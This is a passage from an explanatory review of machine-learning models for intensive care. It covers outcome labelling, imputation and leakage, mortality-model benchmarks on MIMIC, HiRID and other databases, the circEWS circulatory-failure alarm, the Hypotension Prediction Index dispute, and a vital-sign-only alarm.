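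The strict rule also changes which patients the study covers. In Salzburg's SICdb, 93% of patients have at least one labelled time point and 3.9% of labels are positive. The corresponding figures are 74% and 5.2% in HiRID, 46% and 13.2% in MIMIC-IV, and only 16% and 17.8% in eICU. Part of eICU's low coverage comes from units whose laboratory results never reached the database, but the pattern is also consistent with some hospitals testing nearly everyone and others testing mainly patients who look ill. The 17.8% therefore overstates the risk of an average eICU patient, and a model trained to match it would give far too many warnings for patients who were never tested. In two Chinese databases with very few pressure readings, the strict rule left almost no stable time points, so Londschien and colleagues had to count unmeasured pressures as normal.

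Researchers also tried having the model predict the lactate value four hours ahead. This task needs no thresholds or decisions about drugs, but researchers can train and score the model only where somebody took a lactate sample.

### Filling gaps in the inputs

The inputs have the same gaps as the labels, and most models need a number in every cell of the input table. The simplest remedy is to carry the last value forward, which uses no future data and resembles a doctor looking up the latest result. Yèche and colleagues adapt this for drugs by keeping each drug "on" for as long as it acts and then setting it to zero. Otherwise, a single dose would appear to last for the rest of the stay. Where no earlier value exists, Kuznetsova and colleagues fill in the average of the training patients. They did not trim extreme values because trimming had made early predictions worse, perhaps by removing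 some signs of a rare event.

Carrying the last measurement forward to fill gaps hides its age. A lactate of 1.5 from ten minutes ago and one from ten hours ago are identical inputs unless the model also receives the time since the test.

Multiple imputation instead estimates each missing value from the patient's other values. In the common version, MICE (multiple imputation by chained equations), a program predicts missing lactate values from blood pressure, heart rate and other variables, then predicts missing heart rates using those lactate values, and cycles through the variables until the estimates stop changing much. It repeats the process with random variation to make several completed datasets, and the spread between them shows how uncertain the estimates are. Aguiló Piña and colleagues ran MICE once, so they had only one completed dataset and could not measure this uncertainty.

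Multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE) usually relies on the assumption that the recorded data explain which values are missing, which is doubtful in intensive care. A nurse may ask for a lactate test because the patient's skin is cold and mottled, a sign that isn't recorded in the dataset. Patients with a measured lactate are then sicker than their recorded values suggest, and because MICE is fitted to them, it will tend to overestimate lactate in patients who weren't tested.

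Because staff test the patients who worry them, the presence of a test result can be a strong sign of illness. In the study by Aguiló Piña and colleagues, 61% of patients without shock had no lactate test in the first six hours, compared with 22% of those with septic shock, 26% of those in shock from a failing heart and 40% of those in shock from blood or fluid loss. Heart rate, which the monitor records for everyone, was missing in less than 2% of every group. A rule that flagged every patient who had a lactate test, whatever the result, would catch 72% of the shock patients and wrongly flag 39% of the others, for an AUROC of about 0.67. The team's best models, which used blood pressures and laboratory values, reached 0.83.

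A developer can give the model this information explicitly with missingness indicators. Londschien and colleagues add a yes-or-no column for whether a value is missing and a second column for the share of recent hours in which staff measured it. Yèche and colleagues include the density of measurements in one version of their inputs. These indicators usually improve the score in the hospital that supplied the data, but they make the model depend on that hospital's testing habits. A warning can also prompt a nurse to send a lactate test, which then raises the predicted risk further before the result is back. Leaving out the indicators doesn't fully solve this, because values that change only when staff run a test still reveal when they ran it. The safest course is to train the model with and without the indicators and compare the two versions at another hospital.

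### Splitting the patients

A test is fair only if the model has learned nothing from the test patients. Yèche and colleagues split the data by patient, assigning 70% of patients to training, 15% to validation, which they use to choose settings, and 15% to the final test. Splitting by time point could have put a patient's state at 10:00 in the training set and nearly the same numbers from 10:05 in the test set. Any step that learns from data, such as imputation or scaling, should also be fitted only on the training patients.

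The test set should also contain a realistic proportion of patients with the outcome. Aguiló Piña and colleagues added artificial shock patients to their training data, a common way to help a model learn a rare outcome. But they also removed patients from the test set to match the frequency of shock in the literature, so that a third of test patients had shock, compared with 10% of the patients they had extracted. Their random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, was correct in about 62% of its shock predictions on this test set. With the same recall and specificity, about 28% would be correct at the frequency in the extracted data.

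### How leakage enters

Most leakage comes from a column or selection rule that looks harmless because it is in the same table as the other data. For example, hospital coders assign diagnosis codes after discharge, using the whole record, and MIMIC-IV links these codes to the stay without a time. A model that receives "septic shock" as an input at hour six has therefore been given the outcome it is meant to predict.

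Orders to limit treatment are harder to judge. If the database records only that a patient had such an order at some point in the stay, including it can give the model information from after the time of prediction. If the order has a recorded time and came before the prediction, staff already knew about it, so it is fair for the model to use it. But a mortality model will then score well largely by reproducing the doctors' judgement. A developer who wants to inform that judgement should leave the order out and report results separately for patients who had one.

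Selecting patients by what happens later in their stay can leak future information into a model, and checking the input columns won't reveal it. Aguiló Piña and colleagues used diagnosis codes to select three groups of shock patients, 3,397 in all. Their 29,510 controls received no vasopressor or similar drug at any time in their first ICU stay and had no code for sepsis or another kind of shock. Nobody could apply this rule at hour six, because nobody knows then who will need norepinephrine on day three. The rule also excludes patients who fall between the shock and control groups, such as someone who needed norepinephrine after heart surgery but never got a shock code. A bedside model would have to classify such patients every day, and they are probably the hardest cases.

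So the AUROC of 0.83 probably overstates the model's performance, although one choice lowered it. To enlarge the group that had lost blood or fluid, the team added patients with a code for low fluid volume but none for shock, if they stayed more than a day. Many of these patients may have been only mildly ill, and the random forest classed 46% of the enlarged group as having no shock.

The team says it could not determine when shock began, so some patients may have been in shock on arrival. The study therefore measures how well a model recognises patients who had shock at some point, and provides no evidence that it can give early warning. Treatment may also have affected the inputs. A low share of red cells in the blood made the model more likely to predict septic shock, and the team suspects that the large volumes of fluid given to these patients had diluted their blood.

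Imputation can also leak the patient's group. If a researcher fills the missing lactates of controls with the control median, 1.65, and those of septic patients with the septic median, 2.20, a model learns that a lactate of exactly 1.65 means "control". The method also can't be used at the bedside, where nobody knows the patient's group. Aguiló Piña and colleagues describe filling in medians "within each group", but only in a preliminary comparison on 2,400 separate patients. For the final models they fitted MICE on the training patients and applied it unchanged to the test patients, so this kind of leakage doesn't explain their results. Group medians gave no advantage even in the preliminary comparison, where the random forest's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.49 with medians and 0.50 with MICE. Group medians should have produced a large lead, so the team may have filled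 the gaps differently from how the paper describes.

Researchers can check for leakage by cutting each test record off at the moment of prediction, deleting everything that reached the database later, and rebuilding the inputs from what remains. If the model's score falls, the original inputs contained information that was not yet available. This check cannot detect bias in the choice of patients, because those wrongly excluded are not in the test set. To detect that bias, researchers have to list everyone who was in the unit at the time of prediction and account for each person left out.

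MIMIC-IV would support a stricter version of the shock study because it records times for vasopressor infusions and lactate results, though not for diagnosis codes. A researcher could take every adult still in the unit at hour six, exclude those already in circulatory failure, and label the rest by whether failure began in the next eight hours. Patients who received a vasopressor on day three would stay in the data as negatives, as would those with sepsis who never went into shock.

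## Building and testing a mortality model

After choosing the patients, the label and the inputs, a developer chooses a type of model. For predicting death, this is usually logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees or a neural network. These models differ in how much of the record they use and in how much a person has to summarise it first.

### How each type of model uses the record

Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

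log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of death, each x is an input, often the worst value of a measurement in the first day, and each b is a weight learned from the training data. APACHE and SAPS use an equation like this to turn points into probabilities. If the weight for the highest lactate is 0.3, each extra mmol/l multiplies the odds of death by about 1.35. A patient with a 10% risk would then have a 27% risk if the lactate had been 4 mmol/l higher. A laptop can fit such a model in seconds, and a doctor can read every weight and object to one that makes no sense. But unless the developer adds extra terms, a rise in lactate from 1 to 2 mmol/l counts the same as a rise from 9 to 10, whatever the blood pressure.

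A decision tree sorts patients with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest lactate was above 4 mmol/l. Gradient boosting builds small trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. XGBoost and LightGBM are common programs for this. They find thresholds and combinations of inputs automatically, handle missing values and run on ordinary hardware.

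Trees do need a fixed list of numbers for each patient, so someone has to summarise the time series. Piasecki, Adamczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Early prognostication for ICU patients with combined respiratory and circulatory failure*, measured low blood pressure as an average shortfall over the day:

shortfall = sum of [max(0, 65 − MAP) × duration] ÷ total time

If MAP is 55 mmHg for two hours and above 65 for the other 22, the average shortfall below 65 is 0.83 mmHg. One hour at 45 mmHg gives the same figure, and it makes no difference whether either episode comes early or late in the 24 hours.

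A recurrent neural network processes the hours in order and updates a set of internal numbers at each step, so an early fall in blood pressure can still affect the prediction a day later. The usual designs are the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the simpler GRU (gated recurrent unit). A transformer instead compares every time step with every step in the record, including itself, which takes 2,304 comparisons for 48 hourly steps and about four million for a week of five-minute steps. Both kinds of network usually need graphics processors. They also usually need a lot of data, because they have enough adjustable numbers to memorise quirks of the training patients, a failure called overfitting.

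Boosted trees are easier to train than neural networks but hardly easier to interpret. The final model by Piasecki and colleagues has 213 trees, each up to six splits deep. Developers often explain predictions with SHAP values, which divide each prediction into contributions from the inputs. These contributions describe how the model reached its prediction but don't identify causes. If a low platelet count raises the predicted risk, it doesn't follow that a platelet transfusion would lower the patient's real risk.

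### The two benchmarks

For years, teams that predicted death from MIMIC each chose their own patients and inputs. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2019), in *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data*, standardized both. Their mortality task in MIMIC-III covers 21,139 ICU stays of at least 48 hours, and the patient died in hospital in 2,797 of them (13.2%). Models receive 17 variables from the first 48 hours, including heart rate, blood pressure and alertness, but not lactate or any drug. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017), in *Reproducibility in critical care*, recorded an AUROC of 0.8625 for an early, 2017 version of the benchmark.

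Harutyunyan and colleagues resampled the test patients 10,000 times and counted how often one model beat another. All six of their LSTM networks scored higher than logistic regression for mortality, but only three did so in more than 95% of the resampled sets. The team attributed this to the small test set, which had 3,236 stays and roughly 430 deaths. Even small networks overfitted on this task.

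The researchers also tested hourly predictions of death within the next 24 hours, and the best network reached an AUROC of 0.91. Among 100 patients who died, it often predicted a high risk days before death. For many others, the predicted risk rose only in the last few hours, and for a few it was still low in the final hour.

The table gives the main results from Yèche and colleagues' HiRID benchmark for death in the ICU, predicted at 24 hours, and circulatory failure within 12 hours. The AUPRC baselines are 0.083 for death and 0.041 for circulatory failure.

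| Model | Death: AUPRC | Death: AUROC | Circulatory failure: AUPRC | Circulatory failure: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.581 | 0.890 | 0.305 | 0.876 |
| Boosted trees, latest values only | 0.546 | 0.888 | 0.389 | 0.912 |
| Boosted trees with summaries of the past | 0.626 | 0.905 | 0.388 | 0.912 |
| LSTM | 0.600 | 0.903 | 0.326 | 0.899 |
| GRU | 0.603 | 0.900 | 0.368 | 0.907 |
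| Transformer | 0.610 | 0.908 | 0.352 | 0.906 |

Deep networks did not beat trees on AUPRC in either task, although the transformer had a slightly higher AUROC for death. The trees' lead for death is uncertain because the test set held only about 185 deaths, and the published margins of error cover variation between repeated training runs but not variation in which patients were in the test set. For circulatory failure the trees' lead is larger, even though they used only the latest value of each variable while the networks used the whole history. Giving the networks less history made no difference to their scores on that task, so most of the usable information seems to be in the patient's current state.

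Yèche and colleagues also tried giving errors on rare outcomes more weight during training, a popular way to improve their prediction. This lowered AUPRC for both tasks, by as much as 4.2 percentage points for trees predicting circulatory failure.

### Why published scores are hard to compare

Unless they use a shared benchmark, two papers on "mortality in MIMIC" may not have studied similar patients. Johnson and colleagues used the descriptions in 28 papers to rebuild the patient groups for 38 experiments. In half of the experiments, the rebuilt group was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one, and the largest gap was 11,767 patients. Papers left out details such as the minimum stay or how readmissions were handled, and only three of the 28 had public code.

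The team then trained two untuned models on each rebuilt group, using simple summaries such as the first, last, lowest and highest heart rate. Logistic regression matched or beat the best published AUROC in 64% of the experiments, and boosted trees did so in 82%.

The mismatched patients also weaken the case that most of the published methods were a waste of effort. For the MIMIC-III benchmark, boosted trees scored 0.94, compared with the published 0.86. But the rebuilt group had 45,493 stays, more than twice as many as the benchmark's mortality task, so it evidently lacked the 48-hour minimum. It would have included people who died on the first day, who are much easier to classify because their data run almost to the moment of death.

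Four of the experiments used a fixed set of 4,000 patients from a 2012 competition, so the groups in those experiments matched exactly. The published AUROCs ranged from 0.818 to 0.860, and untuned boosting ranked in the middle with 0.846.

Across the rebuilt groups, the same boosting program with the same kinds of input predicted hospital death with an AUROC ranging from 0.79, for patients with sepsis, to 0.98, for a group with data from the entire stay. Switching from logistic regression to boosting usually raised the AUROC by about 0.02. The choice of patients and time window can therefore change the AUROC several times as much as the choice of algorithm, and scoring 0.03 higher than an earlier paper doesn't show that a model is better unless both models were tested on the same stays. Publishing the code and the list of stay numbers would settle most disputes over such comparisons.

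### Scores on MIMIC-IV

*A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs on MIMIC-IV of 0.856 for death in hospital, 0.881 for death in the ICU and around 0.90 for death within a day. The network makes a prediction whenever staff record a ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. It combines the ECG with 801 numbers that summarise the stay so far. Without the ECG, the AUROC fell to 0.836 for death in hospital and 0.846 for death in the ICU.

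The test set was 5% of the data, so only about 90 of its predictions were followed by a death within a day. The data exclude patients who never had an ECG.

Scores have not clearly risen since the first benchmarks. An earlier study, Johnson and Mark's *Real-time mortality prediction in the Intensive Care Unit*, reached 0.920 with boosted trees, using data up to a random time in each stay and no diagnoses. The patients and prediction times differ between studies, so this score doesn't show that the older model is better.

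A model can score lower simply because its outcome is harder to predict. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (Sadanandan, 2026) used 74,822 MIMIC-IV stays to predict, every hour, whether a patient would die, start a vasopressor or go on a ventilator within 24 hours. An LSTM scored 0.760, XGBoost 0.749 and logistic regression 0.717. Patients already on both treatments counted as negative unless they died, so the negative group included many very sick people.

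Adding radiology reports raised the network's AUROC to 0.786 and its AUPRC from 0.137 to 0.191. The paper is inconsistent about which reports the network received at each prediction. One passage describes the latest report available at the time, and another describes a single text input shared by every hour of the stay. If the second is right, a prediction at hour 6 may have used a report from hour 40, which would be leakage. The reports alone gave an AUROC of only 0.527, so any leaked text was probably a weak predictor by itself.

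### Clinicians and language models on the same cases

López Alcaraz and colleagues also asked four clinicians with ICU experience and two language models, GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to each predict death in hospital, vasopressor use, ventilation and kidney dysfunction for 20 of their test cases. The clinicians received the model's inputs as a document with a plot of the ECG, and the language models received the same data without the ECG.

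Four clinicians were each compared with the network on four outcomes, giving 16 comparisons. The clinicians did better than the network in two, about as well in five and worse in nine. The language models did better than the network in one of their eight comparisons, about as well in two and worse in five. When the clinicians saw the network's predictions and could revise their answers, they did better than the network in six of the 16 comparisons.

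These numbers are too small to rank anyone. About 15% of the full dataset's cases ended in death in hospital, so 20 random cases would contain around three deaths, and missing one would cut a clinician's recall by a third. Seeing the same case twice may also explain some of the improvement on the second attempt. The clinicians could not examine the patient, which is a large part of how doctors judge who is dying. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both language models with stronger ones, so the language models' results are already out of date.

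### A model that updates throughout the stay

The Seoul model iMORS estimates the risk of death within 24 hours and updates it with each new measurement. Lim, Gim and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time machine learning model to predict short-term mortality in critically ill patients*, trained it on admissions to Seoul National University Hospital from 2007 to 2018, tuned it on admissions from 2019 and tested it on those from 2020 and 2021. It averages the predictions of three LightGBM models and one LSTM-based network. The team also tried a transformer but dropped it because it performed worse. The inputs are age, nine vital signs, 16 laboratory results and three time intervals, such as the time since the last laboratory result.

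The team compared it with the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), a simple points score based on vital signs, alertness and oxygen use.

| Test data | AUROC, Seoul model | AUROC, NEWS |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, 2020–2021 | 0.964 | 0.866 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| eICU | 0.886 | 0.798 |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | 0.870 | 0.819 |

The model also outperformed APACHE II, SAPS and SOFA in every database. These scores and NEWS are weak comparators for this task, because hospitals use NEWS mainly on ordinary wards and none of the ICU scores was designed to predict death in the next day. Still, the model outperformed NEWS on three foreign databases without retraining, which few ICU models have been shown to do.

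In the Seoul data, the model gave 2.3 alarms per bed per day at a threshold that caught 89% of the time points before a death. NEWS gave about four times as many at the same recall. A 20-bed unit would get about 47 alarms a day from the model. The rate more than doubled in MIMIC-III and more than quadrupled in eICU. Lim and colleagues considered fewer than ten alarms per bed a day acceptable, but at nine per bed, a 20-bed unit would have 180 a day, nearly all for patients who were not about to die.

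Two choices probably made the AUROCs too high. First, for patients who died, the team used only data from the last 24 hours. Someone three days from death is often very ill, but a model should still rank that person below someone who will die tonight. These earlier time points are among the hardest to rank, and the test left them out, although a live system would have to score them. Second, the team excluded patients who had refused life support or had an order not to resuscitate.

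The reported margin of error for Seoul, 0.963 to 0.965, is implausibly narrow for a test with 137 deaths, probably because thousands of readings from the same patient were counted as separate evidence. The time since the last vital sign was the second most important input, so the model's scores may shift in a unit with a different charting routine.

### Patients on a ventilator and circulatory drugs

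A model for all ICU patients gains much of its AUROC from easy comparisons, such as between a healthy person recovering from planned surgery and someone in septic shock. Piasecki and colleagues restricted their model to patients who needed both a ventilator and drugs to support the circulation in the first 24 hours. Of 4,816 such patients in the older edition of AmsterdamUMCdb, 25.6% died in the ICU.

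The XGBoost model used 66 inputs and made one prediction, 24 hours after admission. On 964 test patients it had an AUROC of 0.831 (95% confidence interval 0.799 to 0.860). At a threshold of 50% risk, precision was 72% and recall was 49%, so it missed about half of the deaths. The most influential inputs were the lowest alertness score, age and the lowest platelet count. The team has not tested the model in another hospital.

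Piasecki and colleagues present the result as an improvement on traditional scores because NEWS had an AUROC of 0.77 in an earlier study, where it was used to predict death within 28 days in patients with sepsis. They did not calculate any severity scores for their own patients, so it is unknown whether the model beats SAPS or even SOFA in this group.

The team also selected patients by what happened after admission. They removed 6,702 ICU visits, more than half of the original set, because the patient was discharged alive within 48 hours of admission. Including these visits might have raised the AUROC, because many of the patients would have been easy to recognise as survivors, but it would probably have lowered precision, because deaths would have been rarer.

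The data cleaning may have done more damage, because the team replaced statistical outliers with the average value. In intensive care, an extreme lactate is often real and a sign that the patient is dying. Replacing it with the average would make that patient look typical.

### Whether a larger model is worth it

Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained the real admission years for MIMIC-III under a special agreement. For each year from 2003 to 2012, they trained models on all earlier years and predicted death in the ICU from the first 24 hours of data. The training data grew tenfold over that period, but when inputs were grouped into 68 clinical concepts, the scores barely changed. The average AUROC was 0.85 for a random forest and 0.81 for logistic regression, compared with 0.79 and 0.77 for two recurrent networks. They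 concluded that mortality prediction stops improving after a small amount of training data, and that researchers should move to harder tasks or look for new signals.

Care changed while the data was being collected. The score may have stayed flat because outdated records offset the benefit of adding patients. The test also used only one hospital's records, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from pretraining on many hospitals.

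But other results are similar. On HiRID, no network clearly outperformed the tree models. On MIMIC-IV, the plain networks beat XGBoost by only 0.011 in Sadanandan's study, which needed six data-centre graphics processors for the networks, and by an average of 0.012 over the 33 outcomes that López Alcaraz and colleagues predicted. Adding new kinds of data, such as ECG traces or radiology reports, brought larger gains, and neural networks are a natural way to use such data. There is probably also a limit to how well any model can predict death, since some patients die of complications that begin days after the prediction, or after a decision by doctors and family that can't be predicted from blood tests.

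Boosted trees are the sensible default for a table of vital signs and laboratory results, with logistic regression as a check. If the trees score only 0.01 or 0.02 higher, logistic regression may be the better choice because it is easier to read and so small a difference is unlikely to change anyone's treatment. A hospital may not even be able to detect the difference. The MIMIC-III benchmark's test set had about 430 deaths, too few to distinguish the performance of most of its models, and a unit with 500 admissions a year would need about a decade to record that many.

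## Building and testing a circulatory-failure alarm

A mortality model can simply output a probability, but the developers of an alarm also have to decide what level of risk sets it off, how long it stays silent afterwards and which alarms count as correct. The best-documented example is circEWS, the Bern system from 2020. An earlier version of the circEWS paper, *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (Hyland, Faltys and colleagues, 2019), has a long supplement on which parts of the system contribute most to its performance.

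### What goes into circEWS

Hyland and colleagues used 36,098 admissions from 2008 to 2016. They merged 710 recorded variables into 209, often by combining entries for the same thing, such as different dilutions of one vasopressor. A program then gave each variable one value every five minutes. It filled in a normal value until the first measurement. After each measurement, it carried the value forward for somewhat longer than the usual interval between tests, then moved it gradually back to the patient's recent median. This keeps a lactate of 6 mmol/l from staying at 6 all day when nobody repeats the test, but the model's input may then show a recovery that never happened.

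The model predicts circulatory failure within the next eight hours. If a patient has a low mean arterial pressure or is on a vasopressor but has a normal lactate, the team labels the time point ambiguous and excludes it from training and testing. These patients are probably among the most likely to develop circulatory failure, and an alarm in clinical use would have to monitor them too, so the test results may not show how it would perform for them.

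The team computed 5,278 features, the numbers a model can use as input, from the 209 variables. The last column of the table gives the AUPRC for alarms after the team removed one type of feature, compared with 0.637 when every type was included.

| Feature type | What it records | Invented example | AUPRC without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current value | Latest measured or filled-in value | MAP is 71 mmHg | – |
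| Patient details | Age, sex, height, type of admission | Emergency admission, aged 66 | 0.630 |
| Summaries of the past | Median, spread, extremes and trend over four time windows | Lowest MAP in the last 30 minutes, 1, 4 and 12 hours | 0.606 |
| History of instability | Share of time with, for example, low MAP or raised lactate | MAP was 65 or lower for 8% of the stay | 0.634 |
| Measurement times | Time since the last measurement, and how often staff have measured | Last lactate was three hours ago | 0.606 |
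| Shapelets | Likeness to curve shapes seen before earlier failures | MAP is falling in a typical pattern | 0.632 |

Results varied by about 0.03 between repeated tests, so most of these drops mean little. The feature types also overlap. Removing any one of them lowered the score by at most 0.031, yet a model with only current values scored 0.541. In the HiRID benchmark, however, adding past measurements did not improve boosted trees, perhaps because the benchmark scored time points rather than alarms and used a longer prediction horizon.

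A shapelet is a short stretch of curve with a shape that tends to appear before the event. For each variable, the team cut out 300 stretches from just before a failure and 300 from other patients. They kept 20 shapelets of each length, starting with the one that best separated the two groups and then adding those least like the ones already chosen. The feature is the distance between the shapelet s and the patient's recent curve x:

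distance = √[(x₁ − s₁)² + (x₂ − s₂)² + …]

Suppose a MAP shapelet runs 80, 75, 68. A patient with readings of 79, 74 and 70 is at a distance of 2.4 from it, and one whose readings stay at 80 is at a distance of 13. The program repeats the comparison at several points over the last four hours. Shapelets alone gave an AUPRC of 0.447, but adding them to the other features raised it by only 0.005, so a developer short of time could leave them out.

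The team ranked all the features by SHAP value and kept the top 500, which come from 112 variables. The final model has 142 boosted trees. It clearly outperformed logistic regression and an LSTM, even though the LSTM received the same features.

When the team added variables one at a time, lactate raised the time-point AUPRC by 0.29, MAP raised it by 0.11, and non-opioid painkillers came third, raising it by 0.03. These drugs are unlikely to prevent shock, so their use is probably a sign that a patient is recovering normally from surgery. A compact version with 17 variables had an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.940 for the full model. A hospital could therefore map 17 variables instead of 112 with almost no loss in AUROC.

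### Scoring alarms rather than time points

The model produces a score every five minutes. If every score above the threshold set off an alarm, staff could hear the same warning twelve times an hour. circEWS therefore stays silent for 30 minutes after each alarm. If the patient's circulation fails and recovers during that time, the system resets so that it can warn of the next failure.

Hyland and colleagues count a failure as caught if at least one alarm sounded between eight hours and five minutes before it, and an alarm as correct if a failure followed within eight hours. Scoring each time point separately would not show how well the alarm works at the bedside. With an eight-hour horizon, one failure may have 96 positive time points before it, while another, soon after admission, has only six. A model that flags 90 of the 96 and none of the six has a time-point recall of 88%, but it has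 missed one of the two failures.

Alarm scoring has weaknesses too. Up to 16 alarms can precede a single failure and all count as correct, so precision can overstate how often alarms give staff new information. One alarm can also count for two failures. With the median episode length and gap between episodes from the HiRID benchmark, an alarm one hour before the first failure is 7.2 hours before the second, and the rule as written counts it as an early warning of both. Researchers should therefore also report how many first failures the system detected and how many alarms it gave for each one.

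### How well circEWS predicts failure

circEWS had an AUROC of 0.94 for time points. For alarms, the 2020 paper reports an AUPRC of 0.63, against 0.29 for a simple rule based on the latest MAP, lactate and drug dose. The preprint gives precision at three levels of recall:

| Recall | Precision | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 44% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 30% | 2.4 |
| 95% | 16% | 5.1 |

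Raising recall from 90% to 95% would catch half of the failures missed at 90%, but double the number of false alarms per correct alarm. The team used the 90% setting for its main results.

At that setting, circEWS flagged 82% of failures more than two hours ahead, but the team reports an average of 2 hours 32 minutes from the first alarm to the failure. Both figures can be right only if most of the early alarms came just over two hours ahead, which seems unlikely with an eight-hour window. Recall was above 95% for failures in the first eight hours of the stay and about 83% after the first day.

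Hyland and colleagues expect precision in practice to be higher than 30%, because some "false" alarms were for patients whom staff treated in time. This is plausible, but the records can't show how often it happened.

### How many alarms staff would get

According to the 2020 paper, a stable patient sets off 0.048 alarms per hour. For a unit with 20 stable patients, the daily total is:

0.048 × 24 × 20 = 23 alarms

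If each alarm leads to a ten-minute visit, staff would spend nearly four hours a day on them.

The same paper also reports two to three false alarms per patient per day, whereas 0.048 per hour is only 1.2 a day. Part of the difference could be because the lower figure covers stable patients, while patients whose circulation fails repeatedly also set off false alarms between episodes. If patients with at least one failure accounted for half of all patient-days, they would have to average about three to five false alarms a day to bring the overall average up to two or three.

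That is possible, but it doesn't fit the preprint, which reports one alarm per patient every 16 hours, or 1.5 a day. At a precision of 30%, about one of these would be false, which matches the preprint's figure of one false warning per patient per day. A hospital should plan for the higher figure, 40 to 60 false alarms a day in a 20-bed unit, until it has counted the alarms on its own patients.

### How much the alarm depends on staff behaviour

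Staff may measure a patient more often when they are concerned, so a model that learns from measurement frequency might mostly detect concern they already have. The Bern team tested this for the 2020 paper. The AUPRC fell from 0.60 to 0.55 when they gave the model regularly sampled measurements, and was 0.20 when they gave it only the measurement times.

Random alarms would be right only about 3% of the time, so the timing of measurements helps predict which patients will develop circulatory failure. But the model kept most of its accuracy with regular sampling, so it evidently also learned a good deal from the measured values.

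The test can't entirely remove the influence of staff, because they choose drug doses and no one can recover a lactate result that was never measured. Lactate matters most here because it is both the strongest input and part of the outcome. A unit that tests lactate much less often than Bern would give the model less data and would also record fewer failures.

### Neurological patients

circEWS performed worst in patients with brain and nerve conditions. It caught 76.6% of failures in neurological patients, compared with 91.2% in everyone else. In neurosurgical patients, precision was 8.1%, compared with 30.0% in the rest, which means about 11 false alarms for every correct one. Neurological and neurosurgical patients made up 29% of admissions, so this is a large part of the unit.

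Hyland and colleagues think the outcome definition is partly to blame. Doctors often aim for a high blood pressure in these patients to keep blood flowing to the brain, so a patient may receive a vasopressor without being in shock. Lactate can also rise because part of the brain lacks blood or because surgeons have pressed on brain tissue. Vasopressor treatment and raised lactate together meet the definition of circulatory failure, even when the circulation is working.

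The explanation makes medical sense, but the team couldn't test it because they couldn't identify which patients had high pressure targets. A hospital that records its targets could relabel these patients and see whether the results improve. Until then, it would be reasonable to leave the alarm off for neurosurgical patients.

The other differences were smaller. Precision was 19.7% in patients with low APACHE scores, compared with 30.5% in the rest. Recall was 88.2% for emergency admissions and 93.6% for planned ones.

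### Why an alarm needs a simple rival

An alarm can have an excellent AUROC and still add little to the blood pressure already on the monitor. The best-known dispute over this is about the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI). The review *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* describes HPI as the first commercially available AI model for predicting low blood pressure. It analyses the arterial pressure wave and gives a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that MAP will fall below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. Staff use it mainly during surgery, usually with the alarm threshold set at a score of 85.

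In the original study, the index had an AUROC of 0.95 at 15 minutes before low blood pressure and 0.97 at five minutes. But *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index* explains that the developers counted a MAP below 65 as low and a MAP above 75 as not low, and left out the range between. Critics say this used the outcome to select the inputs, a form of leakage.

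The selection could inflate the score. Suppose 100 patients have a MAP of 70, and 20 of them fall below 65 within minutes. A researcher keeps those 20 as positive cases but drops the other 80 because they stay in the omitted range. Every remaining patient with a MAP of 70 goes on to have low blood pressure, so the model learns that this outcome is nearly certain at 70, when the true risk is 20%. Test data selected in the same way will seem to confirm it.

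The resulting index would be little more than the inverse of the current MAP. One study of 100 surgical patients found almost exactly that, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.99 between the index and the MAP at the same moment. If so, a monitor that sounds when MAP drops to the low 70s might work about as well.

Defenders of the index can cite later studies. *Predictive ability of hypotension prediction index and machine learning methods* pooled seven studies and found an AUROC of 0.89 for predictions 5 to 15 minutes ahead. It also pooled nine treatment studies, in which the 364 patients whose care was guided by the index had less hypotension than the 364 who had standard care. *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Hypotension* reports an AUROC of 0.94 in 282 patients who were not on a ventilator, most of them in intensive care.

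One of the randomised trials, *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, measured how far MAP fell below 65 mmHg on average over the operation. The median was 0.16 mmHg in patients treated using the index and 0.50 mmHg in the others, but the patients treated using the index also had more high blood pressure. A pilot trial in 214 patients found no benefit. According to *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery*, the pilot trial's investigators suspected that anaesthetists had not followed the alerts, partly because the warnings came late.

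The favourable results suggest that the index is useful, but they don't refute the criticism. An index that copies MAP will still predict well, because a pressure just above 65 often falls below it. The 99-patient trial compared the index plus a treatment plan with usual care, so it can't show whether the same plan with a plain MAP alarm would have done as well. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025) made the more useful comparison in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, testing the index against simple MAP thresholds on warning time, precision and missed events.

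circEWS has a better claim to add something, since its AUPRC was more than twice that of the simple rule. That rule was a single decision tree with three inputs, however. A boosted model with the current values of all variables would be a harder rival, and its AUPRC of 0.541 accounts for most of the gain.

### An alarm that uses only vital signs

In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou built an alarm that doesn't use lactate, because results arrive slowly and some units rarely test for it. They used heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood oxygen, recorded every second from 1,702 patients. They counted an event when MAP was below 65 mmHg or oxygen saturation was below 90% for more than a minute and experts judged that it called for treatment.

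Much of the system's information comes from trends. To measure a trend, the program compares every pair of readings in a stretch of data and subtracts the number of falls from the number of rises. Blood pressure readings of 120, 116, 118 and 110 contain one rise and five falls, which gives −4. The program then converts this result to a standard scale, giving about −1.0.

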